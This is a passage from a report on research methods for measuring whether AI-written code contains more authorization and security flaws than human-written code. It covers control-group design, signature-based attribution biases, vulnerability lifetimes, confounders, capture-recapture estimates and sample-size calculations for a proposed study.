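The audited applications have the higher figure in all ten of OWASP's categories, including the four not shown here. AI-built applications may be worse in every category, but the pattern could also arise from a more thorough search, since Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on each application and had people check the results. If 64% of human-built applications also had broken access control, and routine testing detected it in one of every 17 affected applications, OWASP's figure would still be about 3.74%.

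This problem also affects the ranking of categories. Broken access control ranks fourth by OWASP's figures and first in the audit. Missing authorization is particularly hard for automated tools to detect, so a careful audit would rank broken access control higher even if AI had no effect. The same objection applies to Deng and colleagues' cautious suggestion that AI-built applications may be relatively prone to injection and authentication failures.

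A proper control group would be human-built applications of similar size that store similar data, use similar database services and are also live on the internet. In the audit, the smallest applications had an average of 2.13 vulnerabilities and the largest had 12.38, but the smallest had almost four times as many per 1,000 lines. A difference in size could therefore look like an effect of AI by either measure. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by counting the handlers and tables that need an authorization rule and reporting the share that lack one.

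Development time also affects which software makes a fair comparison. The median application in the larger collection of 9,041 went from first commit to last in 8.4 days. Comparing it with software that a professional team has maintained for years would mostly measure the value of maintenance. A programmer's quick prototype would be a fairer match, provided it was also live.

Choosing whose applications to use as controls is harder. A marketing manager who makes a campaign tracker with Lovable might otherwise have used a spreadsheet, hired a developer, or done nothing. If researchers compare that tracker with a professional's work, they measure the combined effect of the tool and the user's inexperience. That measurement is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the tracker with customer data. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers would need people with similar experience to build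 similar applications with and without AI.

The control applications would also have to be human-written, and a missing signature doesn't prove that they are. Applications that predate Copilot are likely to meet this requirement, but they rely on older software and their developers have had more time to fix flaws. Recent applications whose developers confirm that they didn't use AI would be a better match, although those developers may be unusually careful.

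Hiding authorship from the auditors could also be difficult. Researchers could remove tool names from the files, but an AI auditor might still respond differently to code that resembles its own. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this concern, since Claude Code helped audit applications that it had written.

Such a study seems manageable. The audit of 200 applications took about 128 hours of computing time, and a control group of the same size would probably take about as long. Finding suitable applications and having two people check every candidate flaw would be slower.

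## Estimating how often AI-written code causes these flaws

The audit of 200 AI-built applications gave a flaw rate for one kind of software. Someone who asks how often AI causes authorization flaws may want that rate, but they could also mean either of two other quantities, which need different evidence.

### What people want to know

A company deciding whether to put customer data into an AI-built application wants to know the flaw rate, which is the share of such applications, or of their handlers, that lack a necessary check. A security team deciding where to look wants to know what share of all authorization flaws are in AI-written code. A manager choosing between a coding agent and a programmer wants to know the ratio of the flaw rate in AI-written code to the rate in human-written code.

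An invented population of 10,000 handlers that return private records gives all three:

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Handlers without the ownership check | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Flaw rate | 6.7% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

The AI flaw rate is 6.7%, the AI share of the flaws is 40% (200 of 500), and the ratio is 1.56.

AI-written code can account for most of the flaws even if it is less likely than human-written code to contain them. Suppose AI systems wrote 9,000 of 10,000 handlers and omitted the authorization check in 2% of them, while people omitted it in 4% of theirs. AI would account for 180 of the 220 flaws, or 82%, even though its handlers were half as likely to have one.

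The flaw rate also depends on whether researchers count handlers or applications. If each handler has a 4% chance of lacking its authorization check, independently of the others, an application with five handlers has an 18% chance of at least one flaw, and an application with 20 has a 56% chance. An agent that produces larger applications would therefore have a higher flaw rate per application even if its rate per handler were the same.

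| Quantity | Evidence required | Signals that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate in AI-written code | All the places that need a check, including the sound ones | Audits of AI-built applications; platform scans, for flaws visible without an account |
| AI share of authorization flaws | A representative set of flaws and the author of each | Tool logs or signatures on the commits that introduced them; style classifiers, after correction for their errors |
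| Ratio of AI to human rates | AI-written and human-written code, searched equally hard | The same audit of both groups, or the AI share of the flaws together with the AI share of comparable code |

### From two shares to a ratio

Let N be the number of comparable handlers and a the share of them that AI systems wrote. Let F be the number of flawed handlers and v the AI share of those. Then:

```
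AI flaw rate    = vF / (aN)
human flaw rate = (1 − v)F / ((1 − a)N)

ratio = [v / (1 − v)] / [a / (1 − a)]
```

F and N cancel out, so researchers can calculate the ratio without knowing how many flaws or handlers exist. They need only a representative sample of flawed handlers and another of all comparable handlers. Epidemiologists do something similar when they compare patients' habits with the general population's.

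With v at 40% and a at 30%, the ratio is 1.56, as in the table of 10,000 handlers. Suppose researchers can recognize AI-written code only by its signatures and count everything else as human:

| AI-written code that signatures catch | Signed share of flawed handlers | Signed share of all handlers | Calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40% | 30% | 1.56 |
| 20% among flawed handlers, 20% overall | 8% | 6% | 1.36 |
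| 10% among flawed handlers, 20% overall | 4% | 6% | 0.65 |
| 40% among flawed handlers, 20% overall | 16% | 6% | 2.98 |

Low recall alone moves the ratio toward one, as in the earlier example of hidden AI work. Unequal recall distorts the ratio more. If signatures catch AI-written code half as often among the flawed handlers as overall, the calculated ratio roughly halves, which can make AI-written code look safer than human code when it is less safe.

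Recall is likely to be unequal for missing authorization checks. A researcher can count a signed commit by reading it, but can count a flaw as AI-written only after tracing it to the commit that introduced it. That tracing often fails when the fix only adds a line. Counting untraceable flaws as human-written lowers v but not a. Excluding them would avoid much of this problem, as long as AI-written and human-written flaws are equally easy to trace.

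The ratio can also come out too high. After a breach, investigators may read chat logs and question developers, which nobody does for a sound handler. They would then discover a larger share of the AI use behind flawed code than behind code in general.

### Comparing 0.7% of advisories with 5.9% of commits

The 78 cases that Georgia Tech SSLab listed by March 2026 are about 0.7% of the advisories with a known fix. Signed commits made up 2.2% of the commits that Farhad and Dass scanned and 5.9% of the recent ones that Horikawa and colleagues tested. Putting these figures into the formula gives ratios of 0.31 and 0.11, as if AI-written code were three to nine times less likely to contain a vulnerability.

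Even if recall were equal, that conclusion wouldn't follow. A vulnerability disclosed in 2026 may have entered the code long before coding agents existed, whereas the 5.9% covers commits from June 2025 onward.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long vulnerabilities remained in 11 C and C++ projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. The study collected 5,914 CVEs and obtained a lifetime, from the introducing commit to the fix, for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, just over four years, and the median 1,078. Project means ranged from 758 days for Chromium to 3,169 for the network tool Tcpdump.

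Their method estimates when a vulnerability was introduced by tracing lines back from the fix and taking a weighted average of the dates it finds. The estimate can be far off for a single vulnerability, but the errors largely cancel over many. On 1,171 CVEs with known origins, the method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days, or about 9%.

Other sources also find long lifetimes, though they don't all measure the same interval. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives averages of 847 to 1,473 days across package ecosystems. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the vulnerabilities examined remained unfixed for more than a year. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, but notes that this figure is probably too high because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, including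 versions that predate the flaw.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the lifetimes well, which allows a rough estimate. Claude Code appeared in late February 2025, so it could have written a flaw fixed on March 24, 2026, only if the flaw was less than about 13 months old. On a curve with a mean of 1,501 days, about 23% of fixed flaws are that young. For fixes spread evenly over the Radar's coverage period, which began in May 2025, the average share is about 14%.

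If agents had made 5.9% of all commits since March 2025 and introduced flaws as often as people, they would have introduced about 0.8% of the flaws fixed during the coverage period (14% of 5.9%), close to the observed 0.7%. The match is partly luck, because agents' share of commits was lower early in that period and the Radar misses many cases. But vulnerability age alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 0.7% and 5.9%.

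Authorization flaws may not follow the same curve. Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped permission and authentication errors with cryptographic ones and found a mean lifetime of 1,384 days for the group. They found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. However, none of the 11 projects is a small web application. A flaw also can't be older than the application that contains it, so a collection of AI-built applications that are a few months old contains only recent flaws.

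A fairer comparison would take AI-written and human-written handlers from the same month and follow both groups for the same length of time. The follow-up would need to last well beyond a year because, on the exponential curve, developers fix only about 22% of the flaws they will ever fix in the first year.

### Different repositories and different units

The advisories and the commits also come from different projects. Farhad and Dass scanned C and C++ repositories with at least 200 stars. Horikawa and colleagues used repositories created before April 2020 that had received at least one pull request from an agent they studied. The Radar's advisories have neither restriction. The pull-request rule probably raises the agent share, and the age rule excludes every application started with a coding agent.

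*Agents on the Patch Path* linked 31,343 reviewed GitHub advisories to 7,739 repositories. Most of these repositories had only one advisory, but OpenClaw had 629. A fair value of *a* would come from these same repositories, each weighted by its number of advisories.

The ratio also depends on which month's AI share of commits is used. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that, in projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, the AI share of non-bot commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. If the AI share of the flaws is 0.7%, the ratio is 0.43 with December's share and 0.10 with March's.

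Comparing the share of vulnerabilities linked to AI with the share of commits signed by AI creates a bias in the opposite direction. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that at least four commits, on average, contribute to a vulnerability before it is complete. If 5.9% of commits are signed and the signatures are distributed at random, about 22% of vulnerabilities with four contributing commits would include at least one signed commit. A project that calls a vulnerability AI-linked whenever any contributing commit is signed would therefore link far more than 5.9% of vulnerabilities to AI, even if agents were no more likely than people to introduce flaws.

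*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* used a comparison of this general kind and found that AI commits precede human bug fixes less often than expected. For each fix made by a person, the researchers identified the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the AI share of those previous commits by the AI share of all commits in the project. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, and for two open-source agents it was 0.38 (OpenHands) and 0.56 (Aider). The researchers interpreted these ratios as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

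They also call this their weakest evidence because the data is missing between 15% and 46% of later commits, so the "previous" commit is often the wrong one. The comparison also counts only fixes by people, so it leaves out any bug that Claude Code introduced and a developer then asked Claude Code to repair. This could happen often, because 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained bug-fix keywords, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects.

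### Confounders

Even if researchers could identify every author and every flaw, AI-written and human-written code might differ in other ways that affect the flaw rate. In an invented example, AI and humans both omit the ownership check from 20% of the handlers they write for quick prototypes and 5% of those they write for maintained products.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers in prototypes | 800, of which 160 flawed | 200, of which 40 flawed |
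| Handlers in maintained products | 200, of which 10 flawed | 800, of which 40 flawed |
| Overall flaw rate | 17% | 8% |

The overall ratio is 2.1, but the ratio within each type of application is exactly 1. Alexopoulos and colleagues encountered this problem in real data. Across all 11 projects, some types of vulnerability seemed to last longer than others, but the difference came from which projects had more of each type.

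The kind of work matters as well as the kind of application. New features create new handlers that need checks, while maintenance mostly changes old ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* classified Devin's work from titles and commit messages. Among the pull requests it classified, 45% were new features and 27% were bug fixes, compared with 21% and 46% of the commits. Researchers who sampled Devin's pull requests might therefore find more missing checks than researchers who sampled its commits, even if Devin wrote code equally well in both.

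Developers' skill and workload may affect both their use of AI and their mistakes. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers with heavy workloads made most of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities. If busy developers also use AI more often, AI-written code will contain more flaws even if the tool doesn't cause them.

Code review is harder to classify. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged many AI-written security patches despite flaws in them, and often rejected others for inactivity or missing tests rather than clear technical faults. Suppose a team reviews human pull requests carefully but approves AI ones with little scrutiny. Someone comparing the quality of what an agent and a programmer write would want to remove the effect of that difference, while someone worried about customers' data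 would want to include it, because customers are exposed to any flaw that gets through review.

Attention from attackers and researchers also affects which flaws are discovered, so Alexopoulos and colleagues consider raw vulnerability counts a poor measure of software quality.

AI bug-finding tools could change this attention quickly. *Agents on the Patch Path* reports that GitHub reviewed and published 10,492 advisories in 2026 by September 23, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw accounts for only 6% of the 2026 total. The paper doesn't attribute the rise to AI bug hunting, and more code or easier reporting could also have contributed.

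Suppose that AI wrote 10% of all code and caused 10 of 100 disclosed flaws, so the ratio of AI code's flaw rate to human code's is one. Researchers then use a new AI tool to search old, human-written libraries and find 200 more flaws. The AI share of flaws falls from 10% to 3.3% and the ratio to 0.31, even though the AI-written code hasn't changed. If the researchers had searched new AI-built applications instead, the ratio would have risen.

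A stable average age among discovered flaws would not rule out a change in how people search for them. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it fails, to uncover many very old bugs and then catch new ones soon after their introduction. They saw neither effect on average lifetimes in Linux.

### Estimating the hidden part by capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake must hold many more. With two lists of AI-written commits in place of the catches, the formula is:

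```
estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both lists
```

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports enough figures to try the formula on Claude Code, although it doesn't do so itself. In the October 2025 data, searching the author field for Claude's account found 28,154 commits, and searching commit messages found about 844,000. Both searches found 21,971 of the same commits. The formula gives a total of about 1.08 million commits, while the two searches together found 850,157. On this estimate, the searches missed about a fifth of Claude Code's commits.

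The true number missed is probably much larger, because the formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. Of the commits from Claude's account, 78% also had the message signature, so the formula implies that 78% of all Claude Code commits have it. But developers who let Claude commit under its own name have little reason to remove its signature. Developers who want to hide their use of Claude would remove both marks, so their commits would appear on neither list.

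False matches raise the estimate instead, because a wrong entry makes one list longer without adding to the overlap. In a hand-checked sample from the same data, covering several agents, only 75% of the commits found by message signatures were correct matches.

Adding a style classifier as a second list would not solve the problem, because someone who deletes a signature may also rewrite the commit message the classifier relies on. An employer's tool logs would be better because they don't depend on what the developer leaves in the commit, though they would still miss work done with unapproved tools.

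Capture-recapture is a more promising way to estimate how many flaws an audit misses. If two auditors work separately, and one finds 60 missing checks, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 75. They found 70 between them, so they missed an estimated five. The auditors should use different methods, since two runs of the same AI model may overlook the same difficult cases.

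### What bounds can rule out

Researchers can avoid guessing the amount of hidden AI work by calculating the ratio for every possible amount. In this invented example, they have a sample of flawed handlers and a sample of all comparable handlers, and they know when somebody introduced each one:

| | Flawed handlers | All comparable handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by an agent | 15% | 10% |
| Written before Copilot existed | 40% | 40% |
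| Later and unsigned, so the author is unknown | 45% | 50% |

If every signature is correct, AI wrote between 15% and 60% of the flawed handlers and between 10% and 60% of all comparable ones. What we can infer about the ratio from these ranges depends on how much the signatures' recall can differ between the two samples.

| Assumption about recall | Possible ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 to 13.5 |
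| It differs by at most a factor of two | 0.55 to 6.0 |
| It is the same in both samples | 1.6 to 2.25 |

The bounds are useless without an assumption about recall, the share of AI-written handlers that have signatures. If recall were equal for flawed and sound handlers, researchers could conclude that AI-written handlers are worse. If it could differ by a factor of two, AI-written handlers might be either better or worse. Researchers could test the assumption with a modest set of tool logs by taking flawed and sound handlers that the logs identify as AI-written and checking what share of each group has signatures.

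The bounds also rely on correct introduction dates, which tracing often gets wrong when a check is missing, and they don't correct for confounders.

### A study that could answer the question

A direct study would record authorship as developers write the code, draw a random sample of live applications, and give AI-written and human-written code the same audit.

Researchers would first have trouble choosing a sample, because nobody has a list of all private web applications. A database or hosting company that serves both conventional developers and AI app builders could pick new projects at random from its customers and ask their owners to take part. The results would describe only that company's customers. The researchers should report how many owners did not take part, because applications whose owners have something to hide, or no time to answer, may have more flaws.

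Participants would turn on a line-level recorder before writing any code. It would have to cover every AI tool they use, and they would have to mark text pasted from a chat window, which a recorder can easily misclassify as human-written. Some developers might take more care because they know researchers are watching. Enrolling both groups the same way would at least expose them to the same influence.

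Before the audit, each owner would write down who may read and change each kind of record. This would settle most arguments about intended behavior. If the owner writes that customers may see only their own invoices, Alice's access to Bob's invoice is a flaw regardless of the page's settings.

The researchers would then match AI-built and human-built applications on the features already discussed, such as size, kind of data and the owner's experience, and on launch month. They should not match on features that AI use may change, such as the amount of review. If AI lets a team publish without reviewing its code, matching on review would hide one way AI use can lead to flaws.

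Many applications would contain both agent-written and human-written handlers. Comparing the two within one application would be especially useful, because the data, the framework and the team are the same. The researchers would still need to record how difficult each handler was, because developers may give agents the routine ones.

Every application would get the same audit. Testers would create two accounts and try each request from the wrong account, as Alice did, and then without logging in. This part can be properly blind, because the server's replies don't reveal coding style. A program would then remove comments and tool names from the code and standardize its layout, and other auditors would read it for flaws the testers missed. Finally, these auditors would guess who wrote each application. If they guessed right much more than half the time on groups of equal size, the blinding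 would have failed.

### How many applications the study would need

Suppose that 10% of human-built applications and 15% of AI-built ones have a serious authorization flaw. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. These choices correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96. The number of applications in each group is:

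```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²
  ≈ 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025
  ≈ 683
```

The study would need about 1,366 applications in total. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, it would need 915 in each group. Mistakes in the audit or the authorship records also raise the number:

| Conditions | Rates the researchers would see | Applications per group |
|---|---|---|
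| Perfect audit and records | 10% and 15% | 683 |
| The audit misses one flawed application in five in both groups | 8% and 12% | 880 |
| AI really built 10% of the "human" group | 10.5% and 15% | 859 |

An audit that misses the same share of flaws in AI-written and human-written code leaves the ratio at 1.5 but makes it harder to measure. Misrecorded authorship lowers the ratio, in this case to 1.43.

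Counting handlers would reduce the number of applications needed, but not in proportion to the number of handlers in each. Handlers in one application tend to have similar strengths and faults, so ten of them provide less information than ten from separate applications. Suppose the flaw rates per handler are 10% and 15%, each application has ten handlers, and the correlation between handlers in the same application is 0.2. The required number of handlers rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, to about 1,910 in each group, drawn from about 190 applications.

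At the earlier audit's pace, auditing 1,366 applications would take about 870 hours of computing time, which is manageable. Human checking would be more demanding, because that audit left people about six candidate flaws of all kinds to check per application, or about 8,800 for a study of this size. Checking only access-control flaws might reduce this to about 2,500, if they make up the same share of candidates as of confirmed flaws.

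Even then, the ratio would be fairly uncertain. If the researchers audited 683 applications in each group and found flaws in 10% and 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.1 to 2.0. They could reasonably conclude that AI-built applications had flaws more often, but they couldn't tell whether the rate was slightly higher or double.
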